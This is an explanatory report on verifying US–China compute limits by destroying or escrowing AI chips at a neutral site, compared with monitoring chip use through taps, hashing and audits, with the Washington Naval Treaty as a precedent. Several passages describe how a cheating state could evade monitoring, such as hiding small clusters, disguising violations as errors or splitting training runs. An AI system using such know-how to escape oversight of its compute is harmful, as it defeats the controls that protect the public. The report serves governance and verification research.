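# One-for-one destruction or escrow of AI chips as a way to verify compute limits between rival states

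## AI chips, compute limits and the problem of checking them

A chip exchange is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Two rival states, in practice the United States and China, would each bring AI chips to a neutral site. Inspectors there would count and test the chips, then either destroy them or place them in escrow, storing them unused under rules both sides have accepted. Both countries would then have less computing power for building and running AI. Whether this could work depends on what the chips do, who makes them and who has them, and on why two governments that both wanted a limit might still be afraid to sign one.

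### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models, which consists of huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend are AI chips, but the processor in a phone or laptop is not. AI chips cost far more. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the H100's price at $34,000 when it came out in 2022. An AI chip at full load draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres and connect them so they can work on one job.

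Training a large AI model takes many chips because a single chip would be too slow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. An H100 chip can theoretically perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so one running without a break would need more than sixty years. Ten thousand would need two or three days at that speed, although real training runs are slower. Frontier projects, which aim to build the most capable models of the day, need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI.

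Training a model means using chips to process a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's billions of numbers, called weights. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and then run on a cluster of only a few. A country with a few hundred chips left therefore could not train a new frontier model in any reasonable time, but it could still run one it already had.

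Running a model for a billion people takes many chips, because each chip can serve only so many users at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half for running models for customers. A company can switch the same chips between these two uses.

Compute is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training and running AI. Counting chips is a poor way to measure it because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one, so analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform about half as many as an H100, so 1,000 of them count as roughly 500 H100-equivalents. The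 measure is based on specification sheets and leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates what Huawei's chips do in practice, because Nvidia's software is much more mature.

### Who makes the chips and who has them

Most of the companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia, an American firm whose chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Google, Amazon and AMD do the same. TSMC relies on three companies for high-bandwidth memory and on one, the Dutch firm ASML, for its most advanced machines. US export controls have restricted TSMC's work for Huawei, China's leading designer, and Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about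 half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under rules it has tightened and loosened several times.

Governments own few of the chips in these counts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. The chips that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists under "China" belong to Chinese companies, and the listing does not imply that the state owns them. A government that promised to give up chips would first have to get them from private firms.

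The best current estimate of how AI compute is divided between the United States and China comes from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes for itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's shares apply to that total, the United States has about 12 million and China a little under 2 million.

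Two other ratios are widely cited. The first is five to one, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gives the United States 75% and China 15% of the performance in a particular dataset of large machines. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, repeats those shares as a fact about the whole world. The second is ten to one, which the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) gave as a simple total for each side. The seven-to-one ratio is newer than either and rests on a broader count, but its Chinese figure is still uncertain. Smuggled chips alone may make up about a third of that figure, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on known systems as a lower bound.

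Chips can also be in a different country from the company that owns or rents them. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China. The customs-based shares count chips by location, but a treaty would have to settle who owns them.

### Why limit compute, and why not on trust

People who want to limit compute mostly fear what the next generations of AI could do. Scher and colleagues hold that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could lead to human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Others propose a delay. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the two countries strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Such controls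 could also be useful to people who don't accept the forecast of extinction. Barnett points out that a government would need much the same mechanisms if it only wanted to slow AI down or require certain safety techniques.

Chips are easier to check than models, mostly because a model is a file. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could establish that a country had deleted every copy. Chips are scarce, expensive physical objects, and a large data centre full of them needs a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, adds that compute is easy to quantify and that a single company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Rules on AI chips also would not have to cover the devices people have at home. By Plan A's own estimate, reported in Astral Codex Ten's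 *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and the estimates Barnett collects of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. A fixed cap on compute therefore permits more capable models each year, unless the agreement lowers the cap or restricts research as well. Compute limits also have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and give up the American lead.

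Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of such a pause, uses a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, because it can no longer copy new advances from a leader that has stopped. Both numbers are judgments about the future, but on either one a country that stops alone gets overtaken, which makes it hard to give up a lead without a matching commitment from the rival.

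In Gan's model, both countries are better off if both stop, because the risk of catastrophe falls, both save the cost of racing, and neither loses ground to the other. But each still has an incentive to advance in secret while its rival keeps the agreement. Racing is also a stable outcome, since a country that expects its rival to race has little reason to hold back. Monitoring can shift both countries toward stopping if it is good enough to make secret progress not worth the risk, and if it costs neither country more than the agreement is worth to it.

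The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". This means one government can find out for itself whether the other has kept its word. A declaration is not enough, since a government that planned to cheat would file a false one. Checks by a third party may not be enough either, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted makes special provision for the United States and China to run their own.

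An inspector who learns where a country keeps its chips, and how many it has, may also learn things of military value, so a government may refuse entry even if it has nothing to hide about AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. How serious it is depends on what the inspector has to see, which depends on what the agreement limits.

### Stock, production and use

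A limit on compute can apply to the chips a country already has, the new chips its factories make, or how anyone uses the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers all three. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use nearly the same division in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of eight such proposals, to ask where enforcement would fail first.

A limit on the stock caps the number of chips, or of H100-equivalents, that a country and its companies may hold. To check it, the other side needs to know the total, including any undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues would piece the total together from sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence agencies' work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest point of the whole effort. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but a room with a few racks of chips looks ordinary from outside, and such rooms matter more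 when a violation takes less compute.

Limits on production look easier. Few companies make advanced chips, their memory or the machines used to manufacture them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. In the worst case, governments could shut the factories down. Barnett also thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. But most of these supply bottlenecks are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Huawei increasingly gets its chips from China's SMIC, so an agreement to limit production would need inspectors inside Chinese factories.

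A limit on use leaves the chips where they are and restricts what they may compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents has to sit in a monitored facility. The chips can keep serving customers and earning money, but someone has to continuously tell permitted work from forbidden work on a rival's machines. Koopmanschap and Barten list tools for this, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs to see whether the results match.

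Some designers hope to build the checks into the chips themselves. Expert estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered on hardware that could satisfy rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Switching the chips off would end the income from them, but Barnett notes that if neither side trusts the monitoring, both could do this as a last resort and let each other's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power.

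None of the limits works well alone. A country that cuts its stock but keeps its factories open can quickly buy replacements, since the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Rules on use constrain only the chips that inspectors know about. An exchange of chips limits the stock and, unusually, can begin before the two sides agree on how large either stock is. It removes chips permanently, or for as long as the escrow lasts, but it doesn't restrict production or how owners use their remaining chips.

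## The proposals, and why destruction is easier to verify than use

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. This may be the simplest deal on compute that the two countries could make. He was answering people who say that a deal to slow AI would be too hard to verify. He argued that it is easy to check that a chip has been destroyed, but difficult to check that nobody is using it to make AI more capable.

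Greenblatt concedes that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better than this one, because it would let the chips keep doing useful work such as safety research or ordinary business. He also assumes that each government has a good idea of how many chips the other country's developers control, which he thinks is achievable but will take effort. The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves open how large the fraction should be, how capable AI has to get first, and where the destruction would happen.

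He refers readers to "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia adapted for AI. Kokotajlo's Plan A, however, would destroy compute only if the deal broke down, and then only what the two countries had added since the deal began, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

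A one-for-one exchange adds two requirements to Greenblatt's proposal: both sides give up the same amount, whatever fraction of their stockpiles that is, and they do it at a neutral site. Inspectors then have a definite amount to count, and because the site is neutral, a government can take part without admitting a rival's inspectors to its data centres.

### One round of an exchange

Greenblatt doesn't describe a procedure, but negotiators could build much of one from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Although that treaty would keep most chips running in monitored facilities, it has detailed rules for moving chips and for scrapping broken or surplus ones. Negotiators could work out the rest from the protections each side would need against the other.

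Suppose each country agrees to give up 10,000 H100-equivalents in the first round. Each government gets the chips from the companies that own them and commits to those particular chips by sending the other side a list before the crates arrive. The draft treaty already requires registers of the type, quantity and serial numbers of a country's chips, and 14 days' notice before any chips move.

The chips then travel to the neutral site. Under the draft treaty, the countries sending and receiving an international shipment agree on its route and custody with a technical body, which would run the treaty's inspections. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and the technical body can ask for records of who held the chips throughout. An exchange could require less monitoring of the journey, because only the chips that arrive count and the sender would have to replace any that disappeared on the way.

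At the site, inspectors count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the list and test whether the chips work. Without the test, each country would have a reason to send its dead chips and keep its good ones. An owner could also do the opposite and keep a working chip by reporting it as broken, so the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues counts every broken chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

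The site's staff should not destroy either side's chips until both lots have passed. If the Chinese lot fails, the United States can take its own chips home and has lost only time. If both pass, the staff destroy the chips or, under an escrow agreement, store them. The draft treaty requires destruction methods approved by the technical body, but it leaves the methods themselves to an unwritten annex. It also forbids salvaging or reselling components without permission.

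Inspectors from both countries watch this, since neither government would want to rely on the other's word or entirely on the host's. The site issues a certificate of destruction, both sides take the chips off their registers, and the next round can start.

Working in rounds limits how much a country can lose if the other cheats. Suppose each country gives up 10,000 H100-equivalents per round. If the United States discovers after three rounds that China has been secretly buying replacements, it has lost 30,000 H100-equivalents rather than half its stockpile. But China has a little under 2 million H100-equivalents, so it would need nearly a hundred rounds of this size to halve its stockpile. An agreement meant to have much effect would therefore need far larger rounds, or a site that could process chips almost continuously.

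### Does destruction really need fewer checks?

The argument for destruction is that a destroyed chip computes nothing, while enforcing a limit on use requires inspectors to know what working chips are computing. A limit that countries reach by destroying chips therefore needs fewer checks.

How much inspectors have to know about a working chip depends on the rule they are enforcing, and some rules require little. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. A data centre with only slow cables between its chips could run existing models but would struggle to train large new ones, so inspectors could check the cables instead of the computation. This would work less well if developers learned to train over slow connections, which researchers are already trying to do. Manufacturers could also make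 chips that are good at inference and bad at training, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, warns that people could probably repurpose today's inference chips for training.

Inspectors need much more information to enforce finer rules. For a cap on the size of training runs, they need to know how many operations each run used and whether the owner split one large run into several small ones. The hardest case in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, is a country that secretly runs an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. To catch this, the design requires evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model. So the first step of the argument holds for any agreement that tries to separate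 good uses of AI from bad ones.

But inspectors can also verify that an intact chip is computing nothing, by confirming that it has no power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires shutdown as a last resort whenever the technical body can't be sure how a country is using its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even where other monitoring leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Confirming that a chip has no power is about as easy as confirming that it has been destroyed. However, inspectors need to see a chip destroyed only once, while an unpowered chip needs a guard for as long as the agreement lasts, because someone could switch it back on.

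It is hard to dispute that destroying an AI chip removes its computing power, provided that the chip was real and working and that nobody can reuse its parts. But a country can replace the chip unless the agreement also limits production.

It is less clear whether destruction needs fewer checks overall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into four jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that a country produced its declared models and outputs the way it says it did, and that those models have the properties the agreement requires. They also have to confirm that known data centres aren't doing anything else, and that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that the country could use to break the rules.

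Destroying a chip permanently finishes the first three jobs for that chip. It doesn't help with the fourth, because shredded chips provide no information about any chips that weren't handed over. This problem was easier to handle under older disarmament treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap. The navies also had a good idea of which ships were left, because battleships are enormous and spend much of their time in harbours.

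Finding hidden chips is also the task Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. They are fairly optimistic about chips inside monitored facilities, where they expect the various monitoring tools to be enough in combination. They don't expect this monitoring to get fundamentally harder as dangerous AI takes less compute, since inspectors monitor each chip individually. If they are right, destruction is a very secure solution to the more manageable part of the problem. Baker and colleagues are less confident that monitoring is ready, and such doubts strengthen the case for destruction.

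Destruction also looks easy to verify partly because it restricts less. Inspectors have no reason to watch the remaining chips, so the owners can use them for the work that worries people most. OpenAI probably split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it could in principle give up half its chips, stop serving customers and continue all of its research. Its income would fall sharply, but a government that cared mainly about the AI race could cover the loss.

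Destruction also could not replace a cap on training runs unless it eliminated nearly all chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their treaty allows for any training run. If China destroyed 99% of its chips, it would still have nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents, which at the same efficiency could perform that many operations in less than a day. Destroying a fraction of each stockpile can therefore reduce how much AI work two countries do in total, and probably the size of their largest projects. To prevent the training of a model of a particular size, the countries would need to destroy practically all their chips or let inspectors check how they use the rest.

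### What it takes to monitor use

The treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed plan for an agreement that lets chips keep working. Within 120 days of its start, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a declared facility. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

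The limit of 16 is high enough that very few individuals would reach it, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. It also keeps unmonitored clusters small enough that the largest would need about a week to reach even the lower of the treaty's two training thresholds, 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues admit that the limit would be hard to enforce. They expect inspectors to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

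For training runs between the two thresholds, a developer would hand over all its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty also bans anyone from further training an older model with more than 10²³ operations, because a developer could otherwise continue from one of the powerful models that already exist. The treaty restricts research into more efficient training methods too, and provides for interviews with researchers to check that they are complying. Shredding chips looks much simpler than enforcing these rules.

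Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and decided against it. They think gathering chips into monitored facilities is the only feasible option at present "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles of AI chips". Destroying the chips would increase breakout time, but they don't think this is clearly worth losing all the AI services that run on them, since they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use. They also think permission to keep using AI chips would give countries a good reason to join. They don't assess Greenblatt's more modest idea, which would leave each country with enough chips to keep many of those services going.

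Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six ways inspectors could monitor working chips, and think that each could eventually verify compliance alone if states developed it fully. One uses security features inside the chip to record what it does. This could give the most exact picture, but it requires one country to trust a chip that another country's supplier may have tampered with. Another uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. A third uses sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre draws, so that inspectors can compare the total computation with the jobs its owner has declared. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of it, the owner would have to explain the other 30%.

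The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. None needs a new invention, and they can find hidden data centres, which a sensor in a known data centre can't do. But it is hard to say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

Much of the current design work concentrates on network taps, because engineers can add them to existing data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system in which the tap turns the data passing through it into hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but change completely if anyone alters it. The rival country receives only the hashes, and the owner of the data centre keeps the data. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random and demands a check of the data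 they were made from. The owner puts that data into a sealed set of computers at the site, which check that it matches the hashes and rerun some of the work. Only a result in an agreed format leaves the sealed computers, so the rival never sees the model's weights or the customers' questions.

Random checks are powerful here because a cheat has to escape every one of them. If 300 randomly chosen records are all clean, the rival can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of records are bad, however large the data centre is. With 10,000 clean records, that 1% falls to 0.03%. A government that expected serious consequences if caught might decide that cheating wasn't worth the risk.

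Monitoring only covers work that goes past a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a gateway device for capturing a cluster's traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared compute. Monitoring can also produce ambiguous results. If a hash doesn't match, the cause could be a covert training run, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The *system overview* draft warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every error as a violation, but that if it excuses every error, cheats will learn to make their violations look like errors. An exchange of chips would have its own disputes, such as whether a chip passed its test, but the inspectors would at least have the chip in front of them.

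### What monitoring saves, and when it could be ready

The main advantage of monitoring chips over destroying them is that they can still be used. The same AI chip can help write software and design drugs, whereas a warhead beyond what a country needs for deterrence does nothing for its economy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* similarly describes computing power as much more dual-use than the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Monitored chips could also be used for AI safety research, which is why many supporters of a slowdown want more time.

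Destroying chips also costs much more than monitoring them. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, destroying 10,000 of them would cost a country $340 million, although older chips are worth less. The *system overview* draft aims to add monitoring for less than 10% of the price of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For the same 10,000 chips, that would be less than $34 million, and the chips would still earn money. Nobody has shown that a full system can meet this goal, and the figure doesn't include the economic cost of whatever work the agreement bans.

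Destruction's main advantage is that it could start sooner, though so could the simplest kinds of monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the available methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits can't show what happens between them. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Inspectors could also begin guarding switched-off chips without waiting for new technology. Before destruction could start, the two countries would still need to choose a site and agree on how to test and destroy the chips, but these are much smaller tasks than building a monitoring system that two hostile intelligence services can't defeat.

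Network taps are at the pilot stage. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is making a pilot system with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to break the monitoring and publishes what it finds. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. That support is useful, but a working rack is still far from a national network of data centres whose owner may be trying to cheat. The *system overview* draft calls for a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast of when the system will be finished.

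Monitoring inside the chips would take longest. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state cheating in secret, though less secure versions might be ready in months. Manufacturers might then need four more years to produce enough new chips containing the mechanisms. Scher and colleagues hope that adding them to existing chips would take only one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

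The choice between destruction and monitoring therefore depends heavily on when a deal happens. If the United States and China wanted one within months, they could inspect data centres, interview staff, and switch off or destroy chips, but they probably couldn't keep the chips running and still be confident of catching a determined cheat. With several years of preparation they might be able to, and destroying working chips would then be much harder to justify.

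## Equal numbers, equal fractions and equal computing power

A one-for-one exchange that goes as planned at the neutral site can still make the country with more computing power much stronger relative to the other. Suppose side A holds 10 million H100-equivalents and side B holds 1 million, which are rounded figures and somewhat more lopsided than the American and Chinese stockpiles. If each gives up 500,000, A has 9.5 million left and B has 500,000. A is still 9 million ahead, but it now has nineteen times as much computing power as B, up from ten times. If each gives up 1 million, A has 9 million left and B has none.

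Now suppose each side gives up half of its chips. A is left with 5 million and B with 500,000, so the ratio is still 10 to 1 and the gap has shrunk to 4.5 million. B has given up 500,000 chips, as it did in the one-for-one exchange, but A has given up 5 million, ten times as many.

One-for-one terms also get worse for B with each round. If each side surrenders 250,000 chips per round, the ratio of A's chips to B's rises from 10:1 to 13:1 after the first round, 19:1 after the second and 37:1 after the third. The fourth round takes B's last chip. B would therefore have good reason to stop after a round or two.

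### The exchange rate

One-for-one and proportional cuts are both cases of a more general deal in which A surrenders r units for every unit B surrenders. If B gives up x units, A has A − rx left and B has B − x. A's relative lead grows if (A − rx)/(B − x) is larger than A/B, which simplifies to r < A/B. A's relative lead stays the same if r equals A/B and shrinks if r is larger.

In the example A/B is 10. The table shows what happens at four exchange rates when B gives up 500,000 H100-equivalents.

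| A's units per unit of B's | A gives up | A has left | B has left | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 19 to 1 | 9 million |
| 5 | 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 0.5 million | 15 to 1 | 7 million |
| 10 | 5 million | 5 million | 0.5 million | 10 to 1 | 4.5 million |
| 15 | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 5 to 1 | 2 million |

The gap shrinks whenever r is above 1. When r is between 1 and 10, the ratio also grows, so each government could tell its public that it had got the better deal.

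One-for-one exchange has the advantage that nobody needs to know the totals. A proportional cut exchanges chips at the ratio of the two stockpiles, so the two sides have to agree on the size of both first. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the American advantage between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, while Epoch AI's shares imply about 7 to 1. Suppose A has 10 million chips, the sides agree that A will give up 10 for each one B gives up, and B gives up 500,000. If the true ratio at the start was 12 to 1, B had only about 830,000, and the exchange raises the ratio to 15 to 1. If it was 7 to 1, B had about 1.4 million, and the ratio falls to a little over 5 to 1. Neither side could therefore be sure whether the terms were very good or very bad for B.

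New production can also upset a rate that was neutral when the two sides agreed on it, because a proportional cut that does not limit production favours whichever side is building faster. Astral Codex Ten reports a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Suppose A adds 3.1 million H100-equivalents in the year after the exchange and B adds 100,000. Without any cut, the ratio would rise from 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If both had first given up half, it would rise to 13.5 to 1, because the same new chips would be added to smaller stocks.

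### Does the gap or the ratio matter more?

In the race to build the most capable model, the ratio between the two sides' compute probably matters more than the gap. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models. This would mean that each generation takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last. Having 9 million more chips than a rival would therefore matter much more if the rival had 1 million than if it had 100 million. If every further tenfold advantage adds the same amount of time, going from 10 to 1 to 19 to 1 would lengthen A's lead by about three to seven months, even with the same gap in chips.

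This conversion into years is very rough. Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company would take about six months to catch up, which suggests that copying and shared methods make up for much of the difference in compute. The conversion also assumes that both countries keep adding chips. If an agreement froze both stockpiles, B could no longer catch up by buying more chips and would have to rely on better methods.

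The gap matters more for work whose output grows in proportion to the number of chips, such as serving customers. After a one-for-one exchange, A still has 9 million more chips and can serve as many extra people as before. Phillips-Robins and Tan list serving customers as one reason a compute advantage is valuable, along with domestic research and a government's influence over how others develop and use AI.

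B might care most about how much computing power it has left, regardless of how much A has. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, B could still run a frontier project, but with 100,000 it might have to choose between training a new model and letting people use the old one. This could be a serious problem for China in particular. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to accept models a year or two behind and put them to work faster than America does, in factories, robots and drones. Running those models takes a lot of chips. The ratio could also matter to this strategy, because if A's lead is long enough for it to reach superintelligence first, B's advantage in robots may not matter much.

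American politicians already use the ratio. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants the government to approve chip exports to China only while American compute is at least ten times Chinese compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for about eight or nine to one. In the example, a negotiator for A whose minimum was ten to one could give up no more than 10 units for each unit B gave up. With a minimum of eight to one, A could give up as many as 12 units for each of the first 500,000 that B gave up.

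### What counts as one unit

The simplest agreement would require equal numbers of chips, which inspectors could count without any technical argument. But each side would then hand over its worst ones. If A turned in 500,000 old chips, each with a third of an H100's computing power, and B turned in 500,000 as powerful as an H100, A would lose about 167,000 H100-equivalents and B would lose 500,000.

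Counting computing power removes most of this problem, but it requires a conversion table that both sides accept. Agreeing on one could be difficult because the gap between two chips depends on what is measured. Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory), according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, who called the 910C China's best chip in April 2026.

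Suppose A surrenders 500,000 H200s, which count as 500,000 H100-equivalents because the H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100. How many 910Cs should B surrender in return?

- If the agreement counts chips, B surrenders 500,000. By processing power these are worth only about 380,000 H200s, so B gets off lightly and the ratio rises to about 15 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.
- If it counts processing power, B surrenders 660,000.
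- If it counts memory bandwidth, B surrenders 750,000.

The last two answers differ by 90,000 chips, but neither is wrong. Processing power usually matters more for training, while memory bandwidth often matters more for running a model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory as it produces an answer. The amount of memory determines how large a model fits on a chip, and the links between chips determine how well thousands of them can work on one job. Processing power also depends on the number format. AI chips can do arithmetic with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, with fewer bits giving more speed but less precision, and one chip may be faster than another in one format but slower in a different one.

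Each side can exploit whatever the table leaves out. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, but both count as one H100-equivalent, so A would hand over H100s and keep its H200s. The table also omits electricity use. Older chips generally use more power for the same amount of computation, and a data centre's power connection has a fixed limit. An owner who surrenders old chips therefore frees up electricity for new ones, and loses less than the old chips' value in the table.

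A government's preferred table could also depend on how the agreement uses it. B would want each 910C it surrendered to count for as much as possible. But if the agreement also fixed the ratio between the two sides' remaining stocks, B would want each 910C it kept to count for as little as possible.

The two sides could avoid a conversion table if each surrendered the same fraction of every model of chip it owned. Half of the H100s, half of the H200s and half of the 910Cs add up to half of the computing power by any measure, and half of the memory. This would also stop either side from surrendering only its oldest chips. But each side would have to know how many chips of every model the other had, which is harder to establish than a single total.

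### How navies set a ratio in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty was an agreement of this kind between Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The British government's edition, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (HMSO, 1924), lists eventual ceilings of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. These are in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67.

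In his opening offer in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States scrap about 846,000 tons of warships, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928, counting unfinished ships at their full planned tonnage (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). That was about 63% of the American tonnage built or started, 49% of the British and 60% of the Japanese, so the offer was neither one-for-one nor proportional. Hughes chose the final ratio he wanted and worked out the cuts from it. Negotiators over AI chips could do the same, but they would still need to know both sides' totals.

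A ratio does not determine how large the fleets should be. The US Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on policy, had first wanted ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 600,000 for Japan, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Those ceilings had the same 5 : 5 : 3 ratio as the treaty's, but they would have put Japan 400,000 tons behind the United States instead of 210,000. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that mutual cuts could work in Japan's favour by making the American fleet smaller and less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

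Katō still asked for slightly more than 60% of the American tonnage for Japan, citing its geographical position. Hughes replied in a telegram, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that 60% was already generous. He argued that the existing ratio was closer to 10 to 5 than 10 to 6 if each navy's partly built ships counted for the work already done on them. He also thought that if countries could claim a larger share because of their national needs, they would soon return to competitive building. The historical encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes his first offer as an "anchor" for the rest of the conference, and Japan ended up with 60%.

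Chip negotiators would have to decide whether to count chips on order, just as naval negotiators had to decide whether to count unfinished ships. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. That is more than China's estimated stockpile, so counting chips on order would produce a very different ratio from counting only delivered chips.

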